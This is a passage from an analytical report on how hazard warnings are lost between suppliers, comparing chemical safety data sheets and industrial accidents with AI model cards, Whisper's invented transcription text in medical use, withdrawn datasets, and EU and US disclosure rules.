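Readers can also miss a warning because it is not where they expect it. Ajibode and colleagues asked model producers and consumers where 20 kinds of information about a model belong, and the two groups' answers differed significantly for 16 of them. For example, 65 per cent of producers said test results belong in the README, the introductory text file that comes with a model, while consumers most often chose the model card (38 per cent).

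Some of this disagreement may be about names, because on Hugging Face the README file is the model card. The disagreement about training settings is harder to explain that way, since 68 per cent of producers chose the README but 42 per cent of consumers expected a separate configuration file. A consumer who writes software to read that file would miss anything the producer had explained in prose.

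When information is missing, consumers search GitHub, research papers and online discussions, run small tests of their own, or choose another model. One said they would use a model only as a baseline for experiments if doubts remained. These habits partly make up for poor documentation, but only if people notice the gap. A missing test score is obvious, but a card that lacks a warning about drug doses looks the same as a card for a model that gets doses right.

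Only 28 per cent of producers and 31 per cent of consumers in the survey had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. The application firm in the drug-dose example would have to do this to reach the laboratory's card, going back past the hosting service's compressed version and the fine-tuned model. Some of the consumers who had not done it may never have needed to, because they use original models.

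Ajibode and colleagues blame poor documentation rather than lack of interest, and both groups did complain of scattered information and undocumented base models. But when consumers chose their three main worries about reusing models, only 6 per cent picked hidden upstream dependencies, while 42 per cent picked performance that falls short of the developer's claims. Most apparently do not see lineage as a pressing problem, so better records alone may not get them to check it.

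*An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains* (2024) found that firms can see only a limited part of the chain. It suggests studying how neighbouring firms could develop well-informed trust while accepting "blind" trust in more distant ones. This would be reasonable if each firm passed on its supplier's warnings, but if one firm drops them, its customers have no other way of finding out about them.

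When producers and consumers suspect a flaw in a parent model, they mostly test their own model for it instead of tracing dependencies. This is sensible because their model may not fully inherit the flaw, but they can only test for flaws they have heard about.

All these percentages are uncertain. About 7 per cent of the producers and 5 per cent of the consumers contacted replied, and about two-thirds of the consumers came from a group chosen for recent activity. The samples are small enough that the lineage figures could be off by ten points or more even without non-response bias. People who care about documentation may also have been more willing to spend 15 to 20 minutes answering questions about it, in which case the true rate of tracing is lower.

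### Nine replies about D4

Surveys of chemical companies can have even lower response rates. Germany's environment agency commissioned a survey on D4, a chemical used to make silicones, to find out why information about environmental hazards goes missing between companies. D4 is toxic, persists in the environment and builds up in living things. Krause, Stoesser and colleagues contacted 302 companies and associations and received nine completed questionnaires, a response rate of 3 per cent (*The impact of information gaps in the supply chain on environmental exposure*, 2025).

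One manufacturer, two distributors, five companies that use chemicals in their own products, and one association replied, but no importers did. One of the five users said it did not use D4. The survey opened in November 2023, when many companies were busy with the end of the year. Other companies said they never took part in surveys or did not handle D4, and a few misunderstood the enquiry and asked which of their products the researchers were using.

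The distributors and users all said they knew of no information gap that prevented them from handling D4 safely, but some of their other answers suggest otherwise. One user received data sheets only on request, and one distributor neither received updates automatically nor asked for them. The same distributor had taken no environmental precautions of its own for D4 because it lacked information on safe use. Three users had no exposure scenarios and had not raised this with their suppliers, though the suppliers may not have been obliged to provide them for mixtures containing very little D4.

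These answers cannot show how common such failures are. Even if the seven distributors and users had been a random sample, and 35 per cent of all companies had a gap, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that none of the seven had one (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). Seven reports of no gap would therefore be compatible with gaps at anywhere from none to about a third of companies.

The sample was also not random, and it is unclear why the other 293 companies did not reply. Companies may have replied because they had good records and found the questions easy, or because they had problems and wanted help. Some of those that did not reply may use D4 without knowing it, which is the failure the agency most needed to find. Krause and colleagues accept that they could not identify systematic problems.

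A larger sample would not reveal gaps that companies don't know about. Researchers have to compare documents to find those, as Germany's institute for occupational safety did in another project that Krause and colleagues describe. The institute found faults in data sheets even where the underlying safety report met the legal requirements. The D4 researchers invited companies to upload their data sheets for a similar check, but none did.

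### What workers understand

Workers may not understand a safety data sheet even when it arrives complete and correct. *Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets*, a 2008 review, found that poor presentation and complex language were consistently associated with low comprehension among workers. Awareness and use of the sheets were also inadequate in the workplaces studied.

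*Safety Data Sheets as a Hazard Communication Tool* (Ho and Tenkate, 2024) cites two studies of how well workers understand the sheets. In one, about 39 per cent of 160 tradeworkers found them difficult to understand. In the other, workers understood and retained only 60 per cent of the health and safety information. Both studies predate the 16-section format, so Ho and Tenkate examined whether newer sheets are easier to understand. They randomly selected sheets from 2019 and 2020 in a Canadian database and assessed 45, each from a different manufacturer.

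They first applied four readability formulas, which estimate the years of schooling a reader needs. The averages ranged from 9.6 to 13.7, while specialists in health communication recommend no more than about eight. The lowest average came from the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A ten-word sentence with 15 syllables gets a grade of about 6. Replacing one of its one-syllable words with D4's full name, octamethylcyclotetrasiloxane, which has 11 syllables, raises the grade to nearly 18. A worker can skip over the name and still understand an instruction to wear gloves, so the formulas exaggerate the difficulty of chemical texts. But long names probably don't fully explain the high scores, because the sections on first aid, fires, spills and storage, which consist mostly of instructions, also scored above the recommended level.

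Ho and Tenkate then rated the sheets with a checklist for patient leaflets, which covers wording, layout and illustrations. The sheets scored an average of 30 per cent of the available points, and 39 of the 45 were "not suitable" for readers with low literacy. The checklist was a harsh test because data sheets have to serve toxicologists and firefighters as well as workers. With a version adapted to data sheets, the average rose to 38 per cent, but 23 were still unsuitable.

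The adapted checklist also showed that the first-aid advice did not properly match the hazards listed in Section 2 in 56 per cent of the sheets, and that the protective equipment did not match them in 49 per cent. If a sheet says that a liquid burns the skin but Section 8 lists no suitable gloves, even a worker who understands every word may not know what to do.

The size of this problem depends on how strictly the reviewers judge, as it does in audits of accuracy. Canada's health ministry checked 188 sheets for compliance with the law and found mismatched first-aid advice in only 17 per cent. Ho and Tenkate did all the scoring themselves and tested no workers, so their results show how demanding the sheets are but not how much a reader would understand. Their recommendation to add job-specific training is sound either way.

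### Whether developers read model documentation

Developers are usually better readers than the workers in these studies, but they have also complained about the documents. One developer whom Tang and colleagues interviewed disliked having to read "a very long page" and preferred to try the model out. *RiskRAG* describes sessions in which 16 developers helped redesign the risk section of a model card. They asked for short, ranked lists of risks tied to particular uses, with advice on handling each risk. One said that few people would read a whole section of text.

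*RiskRAG* found risk sections in about 64,000 of the 461,000 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024, and 96 per cent of those sections were exact copies of another card's. Some of the copies probably pass on a parent model's warning. But a developer who keeps seeing the same paragraphs will probably stop reading them, and may then miss the rare card that contains something new.

The same team built a program that generates risk reports in the format the developers wanted, and asked 50 developers to compare these with the original sections from two models' cards. The developers had to write to a manager, explaining the model's risks and asking for approval to use it to screen job applicants. They rated the new reports about one point higher on a five-point scale, on measures such as how well the reports covered the risks.

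The developers rated how accurate the reports seemed, not whether the model really had the hazards listed. In a separate test with the settings the researchers chose, only about one in five of the risks the program retrieved matched a risk on the model's own card. The researchers reasonably point out that many cards are incomplete, and for ten popular models, most of the risks they checked that were missing from the cards were relevant.

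Presentation also mattered in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), which tested a card that lets readers try their own data on the model. Twenty analysts without expertise in machine learning found that this helped them understand the model's behaviour. Much of the benefit came from careful design, including the placement of warnings and prompts. A fine-tuner could enter a few questions about children's doses into such a card and see the model get them wrong.

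There is little evidence about whether people who understand a hazard act on it. The experiment with 42 new model cards measured downloads, and the researchers said that a firmer conclusion would need a larger sample. Even a clear increase in downloads would show only that documentation attracts users. A good warning might reduce downloads by deterring people for whom the model is unsuitable.

None of these studies examined the long system cards that large laboratories publish, and no survey or experiment seems to have measured how many developers read them or change a product because of them. The laboratories could count how often people open the files, but somebody would have to examine an application firm's product to find out whether the firm added a check on children's doses after reading a card.

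## Cases traced from the first warning to the user

A case study can show that a warning can fail in a certain way, but not how often, because nobody investigates a factory where managers read the data sheet, cleaned up the dust and had no explosion.

### The explosion at West Pharmaceutical Services

On 29 January 2003, an explosion at a factory in Kinston, North Carolina, killed six workers and injured 38 other people. The factory belonged to West Pharmaceutical Services and made rubber parts for syringes and drug vials. To keep strips of rubber from sticking together, workers ran them through a mixture of water and a talc-like polyethylene powder, then dried them with fans. Some of the powder became airborne and settled above a suspended ceiling, where only maintenance workers could see it.

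The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the accident, reported in *Dust Explosion* (2004) that the powder's manufacturer had warned that the dust could explode, but that Crystal, which mixed the powder into a paste for West, had not.

| Data sheet | What it said about dust explosions | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Powder, 1988 | High levels of dust in a closed room could explode | West's head office, which reviewed it in 1990 |
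| Powder, revised 1990 | Users should consult NFPA 654, a fire-safety standard for combustible dust | West's head office from 1992, and the Kinston factory |
| Paste, 1994 | Nothing | West's head office, which reviewed it in 1994 |

Crystal knew that fine polyethylene powder could burn, and it knew how West would use the paste. But its data sheet covered only the wet paste it sold, which could not form a dust cloud. The sheet was accurate about the paste but badly misleading about the powder left after a fan dried it. In the earlier example of the diluted dye, a hazard also returned when a liquid evaporated, but that supplier had followed the rules. US rules required Crystal to address hazards that arise when customers use its product.

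Before 1996, the factory coated its rubber with a mixture of water and zinc stearate from another supplier. Zinc stearate is also a combustible dust when dry, but the data sheet for that product had no dust warning either. Perhaps both Crystal and the earlier supplier tended to describe a product only in the form they sold it in.

West already had the information that Crystal left out. When its head office reviewed the powder in 1990, the company wanted to dust small amounts onto rubber stoppers at a site in Florida. Managers told investigators that the explosion warning had not seemed relevant, and for that use they may have been right. In 1994, the reviewers noted the earlier assessment and did not reopen the question, although the factory would now use far more of the powder and blow it dry. They read Crystal's sheet and did not go back to the manufacturer's revised one.

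Meanwhile, the revised sheet had reached the Kinston factory without passing through Crystal. This did not help, because the factory's training did not cover combustible dust. A 2005 U.S. Chemical Safety Board summary puts the dust above the ceiling at a quarter to half an inch deep, 8 to 16 times the depth that NFPA 654 treats as dangerous. Laboratory tests showed that a spark like the one a person gets from a doorknob after crossing a carpet could ignite a cloud of the dried paste.

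Some years before the explosion, West also missed a warning that didn't depend on any document, when a welding job set fire to powder near the rubber machine. The fire went out by itself, and the company kept no record of any investigation. State safety inspectors, insurers and a specialist in workplace air all visited the factory without recognising the danger.

It is uncertain whether a better data sheet from Crystal would have prevented the explosion. The Board called the sheet a contributing cause but attributed all four root causes to West, including its failure to notice the hazard when it reviewed data sheets. West had dismissed the warning once and might have done so again. But a warning in 1994 would have had a better chance of being acted on than the one in 1990, because it would have concerned the use that led to the fatal explosion. The Board also thought West would probably have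 cleaned above the ceiling if it had understood the danger, since it kept the visible parts of the factory very clean.

The Board asked Crystal to add the hazards of the end use to its data sheet, and asked West to consult the latest sheets and have engineers assess how new materials would affect its processes. It also described five other recent dust explosions in the United States and began a wider study. The five cases are good evidence that dust explosions were a recurring problem, but they don't show how often data sheets were to blame, because the Board did not describe the sheets at those sites.

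### Whisper in medical transcription

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model, in September 2022. In the model card, the company acknowledges that transcripts may include text that nobody spoke, and recommends against using the model "in high-risk domains like decision-making contexts". It also urges developers to test Whisper in their own setting first. The card gives no rate for invented text and does not mention medicine, so a firm that writes doctors' notes had to decide for itself whether the advice applied to its product.

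In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues measured how often Whisper invented text in the spring of 2023. They used 13,140 short recordings of interviews, about 40 per cent of them with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Invented text usually changed when they transcribed a recording again, so they transcribed each one twice and checked by hand those whose transcripts differed.

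The transcripts of 187 recordings (1.4 per cent) contained invented phrases or sentences. In 38 per cent of these transcripts, the invented text was harmful, such as a description of a violent act or a false statement about someone's health. Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia, who paused for longer, than for other speakers (1.7 against 1.2 per cent). These rates are probably too low, because the method missed any invention that was the same both times a recording was transcribed.

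A rate of 1.4 per cent sounds small, but the recordings lasted only about ten seconds on average. A 15-minute consultation contains 90 stretches of that length. If each had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of an invention, the chance of at least one in the consultation would be

1 − 0.986⁹⁰ ≈ 0.72

Inventions probably cluster in recordings with long pauses, so the true figure could be well below 72 per cent. But the calculation helps explain why people who worked with longer recordings reported much higher rates. *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press investigation, quotes a researcher who found inventions in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings he inspected.

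The same investigation found that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool that the company Nabla built on Whisper. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. Schellmann also worked on the study with Koenecke, so the article does not independently confirm the error rate. It does show how widely a Whisper-based product had spread in a field many people would call high-risk.

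Nabla knew about the warning. Raison and Humeau write in *How Nabla uses Whisper* that the company had spent three years and $5 million on its own version of the model, trained on 7,000 hours of medical recordings, because of Whisper's "well-documented limitations". Nabla (2024) then ran this version on the 187 recordings in which Whisper had invented text and reported no invented text in any of them.

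This is a good sign, but the test is easier to pass than it looks. OpenAI had improved Whisper too, and when Koenecke and colleagues repeated their test in December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text. A model that invented text at random in 1.4 per cent of recordings would have about a 7 per cent chance of transcribing all 187 without inventing any (0.986¹⁸⁷ ≈ 0.07). The recordings are also of people retelling stories such as Cinderella, not of doctors discussing doses.

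Nabla also uses a language model to check each statement in the finished note against the transcript. This can catch mistakes in the note but not inventions in the transcript. Clinicians can still catch those from memory, and the product reminds them to review every note. Nabla deletes the recording unless the clinician opts to keep it and the patient consents. Without the recording, nobody can later compare the note with the conversation. The company says it deletes recordings for privacy and that users have never reported hallucination as a significant problem, but users can only report the inventions they notice.

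The warning therefore reached Nabla, which added safeguards in response but did not stay out of medicine. What hospitals and patients knew is much less clear, as is whether an invented sentence ever harmed anyone. Burke and Schellmann point out that consultations are confidential. A false line in a medical record may also never attract attention, so it may not lead to the kind of investigation that follows an explosion, in which investigators have access to everybody's files.

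### A warning softened in one step

Microsoft offers Whisper to developers through its cloud service. The catalogue entry, *openai-whisper-large*, was last updated in April 2025 and opens with ChatGPT's summary of the model card.

| Subject | OpenAI's card | Summary in Microsoft's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | Recommends against them | Recommends "caution" |
| Invented text | Says that transcripts may include it | Does not mention it |
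| Surveillance | The cost of transcription is not what limits it | The cost of transcription may limit it |

The summary omitted the most important warning, weakened another and reversed the meaning of a third statement. The catalogue entry is for an older version of Whisper than the card in the table, which may explain some small differences in wording. A developer who read only the summary would learn that Whisper sometimes repeats text, but not that it can output words that nobody spoke. Microsoft discloses that ChatGPT wrote the summary and tells readers to review the original card, where they can find what is missing.

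### What has changed since 2024

Whisper still outputs words that nobody spoke. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested large-v3, one of Whisper's main versions, on 42 clips of background noise from empty rooms, and it produced words for 26 of them. It did the same for 97 per cent of 600 music clips. These rates are far higher than 1.4 per cent because the clips contained no speech, while a consultation is mostly speech.

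Developers nevertheless download this version about 4.6 million times a month, eight times as often as its nearest open rival. Some may not know about the warning, but others may have practical reasons to use Whisper anyway. Zolkepli notes that it covers 99 languages and its licence allows commercial use, whereas two of the more accurate alternatives cover only 25. A firm in Malaysia could know about the invented sentences and still have no better model to switch to. Firms that work in English had more choice. Koenecke and colleagues tried the 187 recordings on services from five other companies and found no comparable inventions, although the comparison favoured those companies because Whisper had failed on all of these recordings.

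AI tools that write medical notes have continued to spread, as have complaints about them. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 such tools are in use in the National Health Service and that none is regulated as a medical device. It also reports that Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, found that such tools had recorded the wrong drugs and diagnoses. Some of these errors may have nothing to do with Whisper.

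Even a perfect transcript can lead to a false note. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test in which Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial tools. In one mock consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead. The note recorded the thumb splint as applied. OpenAI's warning about invented speech would not have covered this error, because the clinician did mention the splint. The firm that adds the summarising step has to test for such errors itself.

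### Firms that changed their models

Hospitals have used Whisper despite OpenAI's warning about high-risk uses, but several firms have changed how they train their models because they know Whisper can invent text. The chip maker NVIDIA used Whisper to transcribe recordings for training its own speech models, and included a step to remove hallucinated transcripts. In 2025 it also added audio without speech to the training data for its Canary-1B-v2 model, saying this was to reduce hallucinations.

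Filtering alone may not be enough. Zolkepli argues that it removes the examples from which a new model could learn to stay silent, so the model inherits the fault without a trace in its training data. This is plausible, but his main comparison covers three OpenAI models and two fine-tuned versions, none trained on transcripts filtered this way.

The two fine-tuned versions come from Mesolitica, which develops Malay speech models. Mesolitica also added audio without speech and published its whole procedure. Zolkepli's results allow a direct comparison between one of the fine-tuned versions and its parent, turbo, a faster version of Whisper.

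| Test | OpenAI's model | Mesolitica's version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote words over silence | 59.5% | 16.7% |
| Wrote words over music | 96.7% | 31.0% |
| Wrote words over other sounds without speech | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Word errors in clear English speech | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Mesolitica's version invented much less text, but it also became worse at transcribing real speech. It produced nothing for 58 per cent of clips in which a speaker repeated something. In a medical record, a missing allergy could be as dangerous as an invented one. Some of the extra errors in English probably came from specialising in Malay rather than from the remedy.

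Zolkepli's employer, the Malaysian firm Scicom, tried to avoid this trade-off. It trained Whisper on audio without speech and on synthetic recordings of phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", so that the model could learn both when to write these phrases and when to leave them out. The best version produced text for only one of the 42 silent clips and recognised 83 per cent of the phrases when they were spoken, up from 70 per cent. It still produced text for 48 per cent of clips in a harder set of real recordings without a voice, down from almost all of them. Zolkepli was testing his own firm's work, but Scicom has released the benchmark and the synthetic recordings, so others can check the results.

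These cases are evidence that firms can change their behaviour when they know of a hazard, but they are weaker evidence that a model card can prompt the change. Zolkepli cites the study by Koenecke and colleagues, and Scicom may just as well have met the problem in its own products. It is also unclear where NVIDIA and Mesolitica learned of it. Only Nabla explicitly attributes its decision to Whisper's documented limits, and it did so while defending itself in public. All four firms also train models. An application firm that only rents Whisper could not retrain the model in response to the same warning, though it could still keep the recordings or choose another service.

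### Withdrawn datasets

The creators of MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of photographs of faces, went further than a warning and withdrew the dataset. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reports that people could still download it from a file-sharing site for researchers, and that others had published new datasets made from it.

In 2021, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found that researchers had used withdrawn datasets hundreds of times in papers published months after the withdrawals, as *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) recounts. Some of the researchers may have finished their experiments before the withdrawals, since papers take months to appear. Others may have known about the withdrawals and used the data anyway. A count of papers cannot distinguish either group from researchers who never heard about the withdrawals.

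Counts of software projects are smaller and harder to compare. According to *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023), an earlier study found 21 GitHub projects that still used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal, while a new search in December 2022 found four. Use may have declined, but the new search relied on the dataset's name and would miss projects using renamed copies.

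The explanation is most likely to disappear from renamed and altered copies. During the pandemic, researchers added masks to the faces in withdrawn datasets to improve face recognition, according to an article summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. According to the summary, people often ignore a dataset's warnings, and datasets derived from it can lose all the documentation. Someone who downloads a set of masked faces may not know that the creators of the original photographs withdrew them.

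Withdrawal can make this worse if the creators delete the page where a later user would look for an explanation. Leaving a notice at the old address, with the reasons and a list of known derivatives, would take little effort. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) raises a different objection, that withdrawal makes it difficult for researchers to study what was wrong.

That study also warned of serious problems in LAION-400M, a large dataset for training models on images and text. LAION, the organisation behind it, later published a much bigger successor, LAION-5B. LAION took LAION-5B offline in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found that it included links to images of child sexual abuse. By then, developers had used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

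Taking a dataset offline does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. The developer would have to retrain or withdraw the model, and people who had downloaded the old weights could still use and fine-tune them. LAION released a cleaned version of the dataset in August 2024, but this helps only developers who train new models.

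## Laws and document formats meant to preserve hazard information

Most firms in an AI supply chain can decide whether to pass on a warning. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have made some disclosures compulsory, and researchers and companies have proposed documents that would carry warnings further along the chain. Each measure helps with only some of the five conditions a warning must meet to survive: it must be accurate at the source, passed on, still true of the changed product, up to date, and understood and used.

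### What the EU requires of model providers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and for AI systems, the products that firms build with them. The company that releases a model is its provider, and a firm that builds a system on it is a downstream provider. The obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

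Article 53 requires model providers to give downstream providers enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. These requirements make it more likely that information will reach downstream providers. But the annex has no separate entry for known failures. A laboratory that knows its model invents drug doses for small children would have to describe the model's limitations in some form, but a general disclaimer about inaccurate answers might be enough.

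The laboratory must also keep a fuller file for regulators, and Annex XI lists what it must contain. For the largest models, this includes evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing. A regulator can therefore ask for test results that a fine-tuner has no right to see, although the large laboratories publish many of them in system cards.

Major AI developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these rules. It includes a Model Documentation Form with room for the model's intended purpose, known limitations and technical requirements. A company that has not signed can show in another way that it complies.

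For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act also requires the system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. A small application firm has little bargaining power against a large laboratory, so the Act encourages the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to recommend standard terms.

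### Whether these duties are too thin

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that downstream providers still get too little information. They point out that everything in Annex XII is also in Annex XI, but the more detailed parts of Annex XI go only to the authorities. The Code's form largely follows this division, and providers may withhold trade secrets. As of November 2026, the AI Office had not published the standard terms. The downstream provider must nevertheless prove that its system complies with the law.

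They reached this conclusion while writing a checklist of 94 requirements and 488 questions for a recruitment system built on another company's language model. One question is which faults or changes in a supplier's product could cause errors in the system. A firm that rents its model can hardly answer this unless the supplier announces its updates.

Punzi and colleagues base their argument on a reading of the law. They did not put the 488 questions to model providers and count the answers, and they leave testing the checklist with users to later research. Six of the 15 authors also work for Intesa Sanpaolo, a bank that would benefit from fuller disclosure if it built such a system. But the comparison of the two annexes is convincing, and anyone can check it.

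The missing details may not all help with hazards. An application firm could not learn how often the model invents doses from a description of the training method, but it might from the laboratory's test results. Opening the evaluation part of the regulators' file to downstream firms would probably give them more hazard information than opening the rest of it.

### Who falls outside the EU's rules

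The EU AI Act exempts developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence from preparing documentation for downstream providers, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. Chae and colleagues note that publishing a model card can often meet this requirement, and the card need not contain any warnings.

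The exemption could cover many of the models that fine-tuners start from. Of the 500 most downloaded models that Chae and colleagues examined, 307 (61 per cent) had permissive open-source licences. Some of those are probably too specialised to count as general-purpose models.

A reasonable argument for treating these models differently is that anybody can download and test them. Punzi and colleagues list several kinds of evidence that a firm can gather itself from an open model but not from a closed one. However, a firm's tests only find the hazards it thinks to test for, and a warning from the developer is most useful for the rest.

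Most fine-tuners also fall outside the rules. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said it would generally treat a firm that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A common approximation for training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so to reach the threshold a firm would have to train on about a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a hypothetical model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 5 trillion. A set of 20,000 conversations between doctors and patients, at 500 tokens each, contains 10 million tokens, so the firm would need 500,000 times as much text.

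The computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether the original warnings and assurances still hold. Fine-tuning on small, harmless datasets has sometimes weakened a model's refusals, and so has quantization, which needs little or no training. The compute threshold does spare small firms from writing a full set of documents after every minor change. A firm that crosses it only has to document its own modification, which works well if the original documentation is also available.

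If a fine-tuner stays below the threshold and publishes a model but no finished product, it appears to have no duties to the next firm under Article 53. In the drug-dose example, the duty to inform would end after the first handover. By contrast, a chemical formulator has to provide a data sheet for a hazardous mixture, however little work went into mixing it.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

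The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and left the Act's overall structure intact, as Fazlioglu explains in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. But it postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. For AI embedded in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, the rules apply from 2027.

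Model providers therefore already have to supply documentation, but many of the firms that receive it do not yet need it to prove that their own products comply, so they have less reason to notice if something is missing. Some products will remain exempt after the deadline, because a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before then can keep selling the same type and model.

The package also lets the Commission relax some duties for high-risk products where other EU safety laws protect people at least as well. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the articles concerned include those on instructions for users and written agreements with suppliers. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide which duties to relax, so it is too early to tell whether hazard information will be lost.

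### Reasons to disclose less

Model providers have some good reasons to keep information to themselves. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), who work for the software company Red Hat, discuss several in *Blueprints of Trust*, which proposes a more detailed kind of system card. Competitors could copy a company's methods, attackers could use a list of weaknesses as a guide, and engineers would have to spend time keeping the card up to date. A company may also fear that a court or a customer will read a documented risk as an admission of negligence.

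Sidhpurwala and colleagues reply that companies treat too much as secret, since most training data comes from public sources and the basic design of these models is widely known. On misuse, they point to open-source software, where publishing code helped people find and fix flaws faster. They would publish the hazards and the evaluation methods but share the exact prompts that defeat a safeguard only through trusted channels. Red Hat's business is open-source software, so its employees may lean towards openness, but the compromise is sensible.

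These objections apply much more to some kinds of information than to others. Instructions for bypassing a filter on chemical weapons could help an attacker. But a fine-tuner needs the test questions that reveal invented drug doses in order to repeat the laboratory's test, and those questions could not help an attacker. Fear of lawsuits explains a vague warning about doses better than secrecy does.

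A stronger objection is that disclosure is costly. Chae and colleagues cite a critique by legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who argued that mandatory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform people, impose large costs and crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards are for technically capable firms, not consumers. This is only partly reassuring, because developers who were interviewed also complained about long documents and skipped them.

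### California's law on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to very few companies. According to Chae and colleagues, it covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. These companies must publish a protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

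This could improve information at the source, because a company that has to publish its method of assessing a danger is more likely to assess it. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk of a model giving thousands of parents a wrong dose in separate incidents would not meet that definition. The law also does not require a fine-tuner or an application firm to pass the reports on.

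### The US health-software rule and its repeal

Since January 2025, a federal rule has required companies that make certified health-record software to inform doctors and nurses about any predictive tool it includes, such as an alert for sepsis. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that companies must disclose 31 pieces of information about each tool, including who built and paid for it, its intended use, its known risks, how well it performs, and how the company will monitor it. The company must also manage the tool's risks.

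The information had to be in plain language and available on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Few measures for AI do as much to help the final reader understand and use a warning. The rule also ensured that the software company passed the information to the hospital. It covered only certified software, so it probably would not have applied to the father's symptom checker.

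In December 2025, the agency responsible, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), proposed to repeal these "AI model card" requirements. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes the repeal as part of a larger plan to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC proposed the repeal partly because nobody had demonstrated that the information was clinically useful, and partly because the White House wanted less regulation of AI.

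ONC's final rule, announced on 26 October 2026, significantly scaled back the proposal, as Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. It removes 14 criteria instead of 34. But it still drops the model cards, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, so it is little guide to what the model cards cost.

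Most of the changes in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) take effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027. Companies may still supply the information voluntarily, and hospitals can ask for it in their contracts.

ONC's argument about clinical usefulness is hard to dismiss, because there is little evidence that people act on model documentation of any kind. But the requirement had applied for less than a year when ONC proposed to remove it. That was very little time to demonstrate a benefit, so the lack of evidence does not show that the information was useless. A better test would have compared how clinicians responded to a faulty alert with and without the documentation.

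### Safety cards that record a model's lineage

Chae and colleagues propose a safety card for open-weight models, to accompany the ordinary model card. Its most distinctive section covers the model's origins. The developer names the base model and its exact version, and states whether the new model was made by merging other models. The developer also reports influences that a record of base models and merges would miss, such as training on another model's answers.

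In other sections, the developer reports what it tested and what happened. Under medical content, for example, the developer can tick boxes for whether the model avoids prescription instructions and whether anyone has evaluated it on scenarios involving medical harm. An application firm that finds the second box empty would at least know it has to run the test itself.

The card would help pass on warnings, because a reader could trace the model's lineage back to the laboratory. It also addresses statements that stop being true when a model changes. A notice at the end limits the results to the release described. Fine-tuners are told to refer to the parent model's card without copying it word for word, to repeat the safety evaluation after significant changes, and to mark which statements still hold.

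The template has dozens of boxes, and producers on Hugging Face most often reported lack of time as an obstacle. The lineage entries are the easiest to justify, because a fine-tuner nearly always knows which model they started from and can name it in a minute. Repeating the safety tests takes far more work, and developers may tick the boxes without repeating them. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers may report selectively on themselves, and suggest outside audits and checks by hosting platforms.

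The proposal comes from a position paper, which reports no trial of the card. Chae and colleagues leave the question of whether such cards reduce misuse to future studies.

### Licences that carry the card and the use policy

Chae and colleagues also want to change the licence. Apache 2.0 requires anyone who redistributes a work to keep its copyright notice. In their revised version, the model card would replace that notice, so a fine-tuner could not lawfully remove the card. The licence would also incorporate the developer's use policy, a list of prohibited uses.

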